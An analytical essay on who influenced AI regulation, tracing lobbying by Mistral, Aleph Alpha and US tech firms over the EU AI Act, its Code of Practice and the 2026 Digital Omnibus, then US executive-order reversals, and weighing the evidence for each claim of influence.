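Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the big technology companies. Uuk calls it a success because lawmakers adapted an unfinished law to a new technology. Both judgements are defensible, because Corporate Europe Observatory compares the deal with what Parliament proposed in June 2023, while Uuk compares it with what the Commission proposed in 2021.

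The formula for preference attainment shows how much this matters. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness, the Commission's proposal is at 0, the three governments' paper at 20, the final deal at 50, the October plan at 65 and Parliament's text at 80. The positions are rough guesses, but their order is fairly clear. Each score below measures how much closer the final deal was than the baseline to what an actor wanted.

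| Baseline | Parliament (wanted 80) | Three governments (wanted 20) | A company that wanted no rules (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal (0) | +50 | −10 | −50 |
| Three governments' paper (20) | +30 | −30 | −30 |
| October plan (65) | −15 | +15 | +15 |
| Parliament's text (80) | −30 | +30 | +30 |

Parliament looks like the winner under either of the first two rows' baselines and the loser under either of the last two, so the choice of baseline has to depend on the question being asked. Parliament's own text is a poor baseline for almost any question, because its members expected to bargain and said so. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, says they knew when they adopted the text that it might need further work in the talks with the Council.

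The October plan is the best baseline for judging what the three governments changed in November, because it was on the table when they objected. The clearest loss since then is the outside vetting of the most capable models. Parliament's achievement is best judged against what would have happened if it had given in. Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, described that alternative on 15 November. According to Agence Europe, he said negotiators could break the deadlock by taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to later acts, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

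Sources disagree even about Parliament's own text. Wang treats it as a defeat for the large American companies, because it contained stricter duties than the Council's version and dropped an exemption. *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 report from Corporate Europe Observatory, treats it as a partial success for them. Early in 2023 the lead negotiators had wanted to classify as high-risk any system that produced complex text without human oversight, but by June they had settled for a separate, lighter category.

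The verdict also depends on which part of the law one considers. Francesca Palmiotto's journal article *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (2025) traces the protection of fundamental rights through the same drafts. According to Wang's summary, she found that protection rose and fell between versions and was weaker in the final law than people had expected. Someone who cares mainly about dangerous models could count that law's testing duties as a gain.

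### Two start-ups and their governments

Corporate Europe Observatory says that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". It relied on research by two other watchdog groups, the French Observatoire des Multinationales and the German LobbyControl. Verfassungsblog's commentary *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), written days before the deal, also attributes the three governments' position to pressure from the two companies.

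There is very good evidence that they had access. Mistral was founded in April 2023, and just over two months later its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department in charge of digital policy. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state announce something based on it the next. His remark shows that Macron's government listened to start-ups, but he made it in June, five months before the three governments' paper, and the part the campaigners quote doesn't mention the AI Act.

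Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he said "we need more regulation". By mid-2023 he was helping to organise an open letter in which 150 companies attacked Parliament's text, and in October he said the Act could kill Mistral. His change of mind looks bad, especially as his shares in Mistral reportedly earned him 23 million euros. It is weaker evidence about the French government, because France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues. If he complied, he could not lobby them directly, but he also sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI, along with Mistral's chief executive and representatives of Google and Meta.

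Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including one meeting with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's retreat that August. LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which the company argued that the law should regulate AI applications, not the models themselves. According to Wang, the group found that German ministers had discussed the company's arguments one by one. This finding is the best evidence that Aleph Alpha influenced the government, because ministers often meet companies whose arguments they ignore.

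The three governments stressed in their paper, as Reuters quoted it, that the Act covers how AI is applied "and not the technology as such". That closely resembles Aleph Alpha's argument, but nearly everyone in the industry was saying the same thing:

- Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".
- A German industry federation, in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), asked that September for measured rules on uses of the technology.
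- Bitkom and Numeum (2023), the German and French digital industry associations, asked negotiators in October to keep to the "risk-based approach".
- CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, and 14 other associations urged negotiators to regulate high-risk applications and not the underlying technology.

The Commission had also built its 2021 proposal on this principle, so a German official who had never heard of Aleph Alpha could easily have written the sentence. That makes the match very weak evidence that the company influenced it.

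Wang's thesis is the most detailed published attempt to trace the start-ups' influence. It combines process tracing with congruence analysis, which compares what a theory predicts with what happened. Wang tested three explanations for why the start-ups succeeded where American companies had failed: exclusive access to their own governments, different arguments or tactics, and greater credibility with officials. Wang accepted the first and rejected the second, since both groups warned that strict rules would damage European competitiveness. Wang considered the third plausible but acknowledged that the evidence for it was indirect.

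All three explanations assume that the start-ups caused the change. Wang never asks whether France and Germany might have opposed binding rules without being lobbied. The start-ups' access was also less exclusive than the thesis suggests. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments. But Corporate Europe Observatory had obtained, from the Swedish government, position papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states, and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft met heads of state that year. Wang concedes that EU disclosure rules left gaps in the documents, but seems to have treated the missing records as evidence that little of this lobbying took place.

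Both companies were pleased with the result. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis said that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line". Neither said who was responsible for the result, and their satisfaction doesn't show that their companies influenced it, since a company that had done nothing would have been just as pleased.

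### Why governments might have wanted this anyway

France and Germany had reasons to care about the AI industry apart from its companies' lobbying. A Commission briefing for a meeting with Mistral noted that 73 percent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 percent from China. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended that the ministry become more visible in AI because of the press coverage. The Decoder reported that Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, defended the November paper by telling Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide".

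The journal article *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) statistically analyses 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation. It shows that the disagreement existed before either start-up was lobbying. Every type of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about AI's harms and wanted looser rules than campaign groups, unions and researchers did. The difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This is consistent with France and Germany responding to a broad industry interest rather than to two companies. But the study measures only what organisations wanted, so it can't show whether any government listened to them.

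*Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, compares French and German policy using draft laws, national strategies and public statements. Haziyev argues that France's centralised state and wish for strategic independence led it to protect potential European champions, while Germany's federal system and debates about ethics made it more cautious. These national traditions change slowly, so they can't easily explain why both governments changed their minds within a year. Public statements are also a poor guide to lobbying, since a minister who had adopted a company's argument would present it as national policy.

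The November paper was a real change of position. Agence Europe called it a U-turn, and the member states had agreed in the Council's 2022 position that developers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. The Council's strictest draft, from June 2022, came from the French presidency, though it may not reflect what France itself wanted, because a government chairing the Council is supposed to broker a compromise. Still, France wrote that draft before Mistral existed, and by mid-2023 it had a company to protect.

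That sequence fits two explanations. Mistral may have persuaded the French government, or the government may have looked at Mistral and reached its position on its own, which would be structural power. The test is whether France and Germany would have opposed binding rules if the two start-ups had existed but had not lobbied.

The German ministers' detailed discussion of Aleph Alpha's arguments is perhaps twice as likely if the lobbying was decisive as if governments had reasons of their own. Italy also signed the paper, although none of these accounts names an Italian start-up that pushed for it. That is perhaps two-thirds as likely if the lobbying was decisive. Starting from even odds, the two pieces of evidence together give a probability of about 57 percent that the lobbying was decisive. Reasonable changes to the two ratios move the result anywhere from 38 to 75 percent, so the evidence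 hardly favours either explanation.

Mistral has a somewhat stronger claim to have influenced the rules on open-source models. Parliament's text had given their developers no exemption. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral, and the final deal included one. But the code-hosting company GitHub, the German open-source group LAION, and Google had also asked for special treatment of open source. Macron's support probably helped, and Mistral was the obvious reason for it, but the clause had many other supporters.

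### What American companies asked for and got

American companies and their trade groups had far more recorded contact with EU officials than the start-ups. For *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings mentioning AI that members of the European Parliament had registered by 12 October 2023. Of 277 meetings that year, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society groups. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

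(In March 2024 the same group put the corporate share of senior Commission officials' meetings for 2023 at 78 percent, although 84 out of 97 is 87 percent. The later figure may include the end of the year.)

These figures are good evidence of unequal access but weak evidence of influence. Parliament held 225 of its 277 meetings before it adopted its position in June, and that position still contained binding duties the companies disliked. Companies can also seek meetings because they are losing. The busiest month was March, just after the lead negotiators had proposed strict obligations.

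The companies' written requests are more useful, because it is possible to compare them with the final text.

| Request in 2022 and 2023 | Who made it | Final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses and leave models alone | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Rejected |
| Scrap the tier for advanced models | Google | Rejected |
| Drop the summary of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Rejected, in substance |
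| Limit the heavier duties to the most capable models | Microsoft | Accepted |
| Remove the requirement for independent experts | Microsoft | Largely accepted |
| Exempt models not placed on the market | Microsoft | Accepted for internal research |

Microsoft did best, but it asked for things it already had reason to expect. On 13 October 2023, four days before the press first reported the tiered plan, it sent member states an updated position asking them to regulate only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the company had inside information about the talks, which seems right. But if Microsoft adapted its request to a plan that negotiators were already discussing, the match shows that it was well informed, not that it invented the plan. The weakening of the requirement for independent experts is a better candidate for influence, because the October plan still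 included outside vetting and the deal mostly didn't. The US government had also suggested in August that experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent".

The timing of objections also helps show who could have influenced the Council's retreat in 2022. France's June draft would have applied some of the high-risk rules directly. Google told the Commission in July that several of them were impractical or even impossible to follow, and French, Greek and Czech technology associations objected in September. By the end of September, a new draft had left the details to a later act. The US government complained in October, and Microsoft and 22 other companies and research bodies wrote to the Czech presidency in November. Both came too late to cause the change, although they may have helped to keep it. Google and the European associations all objected early enough to have influenced it.

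The best evidence of influence comes from Tudorache himself. In *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lin, 2024), a collection of interviews and essays from people who had worked on or with the Act, he described how the larger American companies' arguments had changed. They first said that foundation models needed no rules because the risks came from whoever built products on them, and then that revealing training data would expose trade secrets. Once they saw that they would have duties anyway, they asked for flexibility, because the technology was new and nobody had agreed on how to test it. Tudorache calls this "a very good argument" and says negotiators used it. They listed the duties in the law and left the methods to a code of practice that the Commission would draw up with developers.

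Tudorache, an official with formal power, had little reason to invent his admission that companies changed a provision, though it does make him look open-minded. He says he treated companies as contributors to the debate, not as lobbyists. The three governments had also asked for a code, but they wanted it to replace binding duties. Both the American companies and the governments therefore probably influenced the code in the final law, and Tudorache's account doesn't separate their influence.

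### The deadline

Spain chaired the Council until the end of December 2023. Wang explains that if the talks had failed, Belgium, which chaired next, would have had only a few weeks to finish them before Parliament dissolved for the June 2024 elections. The deadline is a good explanation for the December deal, and the three days of almost nonstop talks that led to it are hard to explain otherwise.

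The deadline explains much less about what the deal contained, because a deadline puts pressure on both sides and favours whichever would lose less if the talks failed. France, Germany and Italy could live without rules for foundation models, so on that point they would have lost less from a collapse than Parliament. But they said they wanted an AI Act, and they would have taken much of the blame for killing it. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure". The letter made the consequences of a collapse easier to see, but none of these sources shows that it changed a minister's mind.

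France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law in the Council, so Spain had to win over at least some of them. Peter Ide-Kostic, a Parliament official who supported the work on the Act, told Lin's journal that Carme Artigas, who led the talks for Spain, was instrumental in bringing France and Germany to the table. Parliament was on the other side of the negotiations, so he had no obvious reason to flatter her.

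### Why the rules stayed binding

The three governments did not get their main demand. The duties are in the law, and the Commission can impose fines without waiting for repeated breaches of a code. The explanation that Parliament insisted on this passes a hoop test, because it requires that Parliament's negotiators resisted in public or in the talks, and they did both. They walked out of a meeting in November when the three governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, and days later Benifei rejected leaving the matter to later acts.

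The change in the computing threshold for the heavier duties is a more specific clue. The Commission's compromise of 20 November set it at $10^{26}$ operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order three weeks earlier. The final deal set it at $10^{25}$, a tenth as much. This moved the text towards Parliament's position and away from the three governments' in the last three weeks before the deadline. Parliament most likely asked for the change, but Spain or the Commission could also have proposed it, and only minutes or dated drafts from the final sessions would show who did.

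Researchers and campaigners had more influence earlier, on whether the law would have such rules at all. Uuk's institute asked for them in 2021, and his biography credits him with helping to shape the provisions, though he has an interest in saying so. Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's first draft and a critic of the rules, gives a similar account. He told a Swiss newspaper in September 2025 that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post that opposes the Act, describes the interview and mentions the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Uuk and Mazzini's agreement that the alarm mattered is stronger evidence than either account alone, because Uuk thinks the campaigners were right and Mazzini thinks they were alarmist.

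### What insiders remember about ChatGPT

Insiders disagree about whether ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, caused the rules or only sped them up. Mazzini says that the Council was a week from finishing its position when ChatGPT appeared, and that lawmakers then added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law. Ide-Kostic also calls ChatGPT the main factor. Tudorache says that Parliament's negotiators had already decided on a special regime for foundation models in the autumn of 2022, about a month before the release.

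The drafts mostly support Tudorache. France had proposed duties for general-purpose systems in June 2022. Wang also cites a Parliament draft, reported on 12 December 2022, with a margin note that negotiators would deal with general-purpose AI separately. The report came twelve days after ChatGPT's release, so the note doesn't prove that they had decided this earlier, but it suggests that they had already done some work on the issue. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst agree with Mazzini on the narrower point that the provisions came late and depart from the rest of the law, which treats AI systems like products that have to meet safety standards.

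Each of these people also had a reason to remember events as they did. Mazzini wrote the version without these rules, now doubts whether AI technology should be regulated at all, and can blame the Act's problems on what others added. Tudorache negotiated the rules and prefers to describe them as foresight. He exaggerates when he says the Council's mandate had "nothing" on the subject. The Council's 2022 position covered general-purpose AI systems, although it left the details for later and had no separate category for foundation models.

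Mazzini also uses deadline pressure to explain why lawmakers added rules, whereas Wang uses it to explain why they weakened them. If it can explain both results, it is little help in choosing between explanations of the final text.

### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In February 2024, less than three months after negotiations on the Act ended, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. It invested 15 million euros, and Mistral agreed to train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. This embarrassed those who had defended lighter rules as a way to protect Europe's independence from American companies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been discussing the deal during the negotiations. He also reported that people involved had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members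 of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

The partnership is good evidence that Mistral's interests were closer to Microsoft's than its talk of European sovereignty implied. This was already partly visible, since Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta and one of its main investors was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. But the partnership is weak evidence that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Mistral had its own reason to oppose duties on model developers, and Microsoft invests in AI companies worldwide. Large companies could also have eased their own lobbying once a sympathetic European start-up was making their case, without any agreement with it.

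Suppose that, before Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership, an investigator saw a 5 percent chance that Mistral was a front for Microsoft. If such a partnership had a 50 percent probability if Mistral was a front and a 15 percent probability if it was not, the announcement would raise the investigator's estimate to about 15 percent. The date when the companies first discussed the investment would be more informative. If they first spoke in January 2024, it would be very unlikely that Mistral had been a front. If they were already negotiating in October 2023, Mistral would have had a motive to please Microsoft while it was lobbying the French government, but an investigator would still need evidence that Microsoft had asked it for something.

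## What was changed in Europe after the AI Act passed

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but much of what it would require was still undecided because it states many duties in general terms. For example, the developer of a very capable model must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but which risks count and how to test for them are set out in later documents. The Commission issues guidelines and templates, standards bodies write technical standards, and lawmakers can amend the Act or move its deadlines.

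Few people watch these decisions, even ones that bind every company, such as how developers of general-purpose models must summarize their training data for the public. The Act lists this summary among the subjects for the code of practice, which nearly 1,000 people were helping to prepare, but the Commission's AI Office wrote the template itself. It showed the participants its preliminary ideas once and took written comments. The decision to write the template separately mattered because companies can decline to sign the code, but they all have to use the template.

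### Drafting the Code of Practice

The code of practice tells developers how they can meet the Act's duties until technical standards exist. A developer that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and one that refuses must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The AI Office opened the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed 13 unpaid independent experts as chairs. They wrote the text and published drafts in November, December and March. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The chairs didn't need a consensus, and they sometimes adopted rules that most participants disliked.

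The table draws on *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a think-tank brief that compares the drafts, and *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025), a report Corporate Europe Observatory wrote with LobbyControl.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | At first a risk developers must assess, then optional | No optional list, but discrimination is not a named risk |
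| Copyright in training data | Checks on datasets bought or borrowed from others, later softened to "reasonable efforts" | Mostly limited to data that developers collect by crawling the web |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Removed |
| Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk | Included | Kept, except for models similar to ones already found safe |
| Public summaries of safety documents | Included | Kept |

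### Access to the chairs

Developers had more contact with the chairs than anyone else did. The AI Office invited them to separate workshops, and 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations joined large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted for one another's. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

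Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The separate workshops make the second claim hard to accept. The Commission had a better answer in the Act itself, which lets developers "participate" in drawing up a code but lets civil society groups only "support the process". The chairs could also meet anyone else who asked.

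Paul Nemitz, who had just retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a nonprofit, made a more serious charge about the last few months. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that a few American companies were getting private meetings and were the only ones to see the latest text. They wanted a stricter code and named no source. But experts from the working groups also told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less open around the time of the third draft. The whistleblower protections disappeared after that draft, when outsiders could see the least.

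Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported a complaint to the EU Ombudsman about the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award while doing the work. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. This work gave them some chance to affect what the chairs read, but the Observatory doesn't trace any clause to them.

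### Did the companies change the text?

The best evidence that companies influenced the drafting concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft each sent EU governments a confidential paper arguing that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the risks developers must assess to the optional ones. Their wording was identical, so they had almost certainly coordinated or copied from the same source. The third draft made this change. Torchio and Goodger place it in the second draft, which would mean that the papers came too late to cause it, but the companies are unlikely to have requested a change that had already been made.

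The chairs may also have had a legal reason. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and much simpler software can discriminate. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act defines systemic risk and suggested that the subject might belong in its own guidelines. So it had doubts about the chairs' approach before the companies could comment on that draft, though they had already commented on the first. The companies' papers probably helped, but the chairs might have reached the same result without them.

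A participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Outside evaluation survived and the copyright rules became much weaker, which is consistent with pressure having mattered. However, different chairs wrote the two chapters, and the copyright chairs may simply have been more cautious.

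The US government probably did not cause the changes in the third draft. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter attacking the code, but the press reported this only in late April, more than a month after that draft appeared. The letter could have affected the final version, though European lawmakers were already pushing the other way. In March a group of them, including Brando Benifei, complained to the Commission that the drafts were watering down the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The optional list was gone by July.

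The companies' main advantage was that the Commission wanted their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the code was finished, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the chairs didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The Commission also had leverage, because it could write common rules if the code failed.

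Twenty-six companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing also brought a year's grace and a promise of more lenient enforcement, so the signatures don't show that the companies were happy with the text.

### Amending the Act before it applied

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. Its most important change was to delay the duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loans, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The table compares the proposal, as summarised in Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, with the resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

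| Subject | AI Act as passed | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Duties from August 2026 | Six months after standards or similar guidance are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties from August 2027 | 12 months after they are ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Registering systems that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required, with less detail |
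| Staff's understanding of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission promote it | Companies must support it, with no set level |
| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | High-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All systems and models, if necessary | All systems and models, if strictly necessary |
| "Nudification" apps | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |

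The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9. Negotiators failed to agree on a text on 29 April but had agreed on one by 8 May. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk uses would have begun.

The tight deadline gave the Commission a good deal of control over the agenda. By spring, rejecting the delay would have meant imposing duties that many companies didn't yet know how to meet. Legislators still changed other parts of the package.

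### Who wanted the delay

Industry certainly asked for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares clauses of the proposal with lobby papers. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, wanted the duties to wait until at least 12 months after the standards were ready. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. In its April letter, the US government had also pressed for a pause. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DigitalEurope describes itself as leading industry's calls for simplification since early 2025, though this is weak evidence that it persuaded anyone.

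The rival explanation is that the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC, the two private bodies that write the technical standards companies can use to show they comply, had not finished. Many governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups that autumn, and both called for timely standards and guidance. The German AI Association supported the study, but the civil society groups had no wish to give companies an excuse. The EU's data protection authorities, which opposed other parts of the package, also accepted that the Act had implementation problems.

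Nobody disputes that the standards were late, so the lateness alone can't settle the question. Companies would have used it as an argument in any case. Three other clues are more useful:

- **The Commission's earlier thinking.** In May 2025 the press reported that it was considering a pause. Torchio and Goodger write that it had contemplated one only if the standards ran into trouble. This favours the standards explanation, though the Commission had an interest in saying so.
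- **The form of the delay.** The Commission tied the new dates to the standards, as one would expect if the standards were the reason. But CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for the same link, so this clue is weak. For high-risk uses the Commission gave companies six months after the standards, half of what the two associations wanted.
- **What it left alone.** The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not suspend them. They were the rules that the largest American developers and the US government had attacked most. If their pressure had been decisive, the Commission would probably have offered some relief there.

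Late standards were therefore probably enough to cause some delay, and American pressure was probably not the main cause. European companies that make or use high-risk systems gained more from the delay than the big model developers did. Governments also wanted simpler digital rules. Poland made this a priority when it chaired the Council, and the EU's national leaders asked for "ambitious simplification packages" in October 2025. These general requests don't show which governments asked for this particular delay.

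The final dates are weak evidence of influence. CCIA asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the law sets those dates. But they were already the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so CCIA was choosing between options the Commission had written. The Council and Parliament both dropped the link between the deadlines and the standards, which telecoms companies and small-business associations had wanted to keep.

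### The rest of the package

Lobbying better explains the changes to registration, staff training and sensitive data, which late standards can't account for. DigitalEurope and another association, Dot Europe, had asked the Commission to end registration. Google had asked it to let developers use sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the proposal did almost exactly that. The Commission's call for evidence closed on 14 October, only five weeks before the proposal, so a request first made there probably came too late to shape it. DigitalEurope had published its recommendations in June, which makes its influence more plausible.

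Campaigners, doctors and the data protection authorities objected to ending registration, and the Council and Parliament both restored it in a simpler form. Industry did slightly better on registration than under the Act as passed, but worse than under the proposal.

Machinery makers did better. The final law takes AI in machinery out of most of the Act and leaves it to the EU's machinery rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* credits lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the companies Siemens and ASML. A wiki is a weak source for this, and the drafts raise doubts about Merz's role. A chancellor would normally act through the Council, but in March the Council had asked only for guidance on AI in products, while Parliament's committees wanted lighter duties. Merz could have worked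 through Parliament instead, since his party belongs to the same European group as Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators.

In March, the Council and the committees both added a ban on nudification apps to the Commission's proposal, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and other systems that foreseeably produce such material because their makers took no reasonable precautions. Some companies had wanted fewer rules, but asking lawmakers to reopen an act carries the risk that they will add new ones, as they did here.

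In a less visible change, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission to use that power against companies that refused to sign the Code of Practice. None of the lobby papers quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl contains a request for this change, so it could have come from a lawyer tidying up the text or from an unpublished request.

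The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. By August 2027 it must also decide which makers of other products can skip duties that existing product laws already cover.

### Evidence compared with 2023

The public record is better for the Omnibus than for the 2023 negotiations because companies put many of their Omnibus requests in writing in a public consultation. Researchers had to reconstruct the 2023 negotiations from leaked drafts, internal documents that Corporate Europe Observatory analysed, and insiders' later accounts.

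A Bavarian business association also posted the negotiators' working table, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The 228-page table sets the three institutions' versions beside the agreed text and often notes whose wording prevailed. The agreed text allows lighter duties where product law already gives equal protection. None of the three versions contains that passage, so the negotiators probably devised it as a compromise with Parliament. The table doesn't record who persuaded each institution. The Commission considered the changes technical, so it skipped an impact assessment, which would normally have compared the options, including a shorter delay or none.

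The dated drafts of the Code of Practice show what changed, but the reasons for the changes are hard to establish. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received minutes of the developers' workshops. The chairs know the most about who asked for each change, but they signed a declaration that forbids them, until 10 July 2030, to disclose details of the drafting without the AI Office's permission.

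## Who was behind the reversals of US executive orders on AI

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised more than a year earlier. His administration's turn towards reviewing new AI models in 2026 is harder to explain. Trump called off one order on 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony, and signed a slightly weaker one on 2 June. On 29 September he and a group of AI companies signed a voluntary accord that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly drafted. The administration probably acted because new models had dangerous hacking abilities. It probably required so little because of a few people who could speak to Trump directly, but almost everything known about what they did comes from unnamed sources.

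### The end of Biden's order

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden's order, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, mostly with instructions to federal agencies. Its main demand on companies was that developers of the largest models tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. Trump cancelled it as one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed a replacement that told senior officials to look for measures that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI and let them keep the rest. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the instruction slightly more strongly, as one to terminate Biden's measures regulating advanced models.

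The reporting duty ended, and the Commerce Department never finished the regulation that would have made it routine. But the department's AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was still testing models in 2026, so the administration had an existing testing program to build on when it changed its mind.

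The simplest explanation of the revocation is that Trump had promised it during his campaign. In a speech in Iowa in December 2023 he said he would cancel the order on his first day, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge, so it would have been surprising if he had kept the order. But this doesn't explain who decided in 2023 that he should make the promise.

Donors from the technology industry are unlikely to be the source of Trump's pledge. Elon Musk, the investor David Sacks and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz endorsed him in June and July 2024, at least six months after the Iowa speech. They may have helped keep the pledge alive, and the platform's complaint that the order "hinders AI Innovation" sounds like them. Its other complaint, about "Radical Leftwing ideas", is closer to the speech, in which Trump also promised to stop the use of AI for censorship.

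A general wish to undo Biden's acts explains the other 77 documents on the list, but it doesn't fully explain Trump's treatment of AI. Trump didn't revoke Biden's 14 January order to speed up data centre construction until July 2025. His staff may have overlooked it or liked it. Biden had also kept the two AI orders that Trump signed in his first term, so new presidents don't cancel such orders automatically.

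Advisers had more influence on the policy that followed the revocation. Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, and his January order made Sacks one of the officials responsible for a national AI plan. The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" and favours leaving companies alone. Sacks can reasonably claim credit for that policy but almost none for the revocation, which Trump would very probably have carried out even if no technology investor had supported him.

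### A ceremony without a signature

Apart from its December 2025 order against state AI laws, the administration kept mostly to this hands-off approach until April 2026. Anthropic then announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and restricted it to selected partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives. On 17 April, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). At the time, the government was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk".

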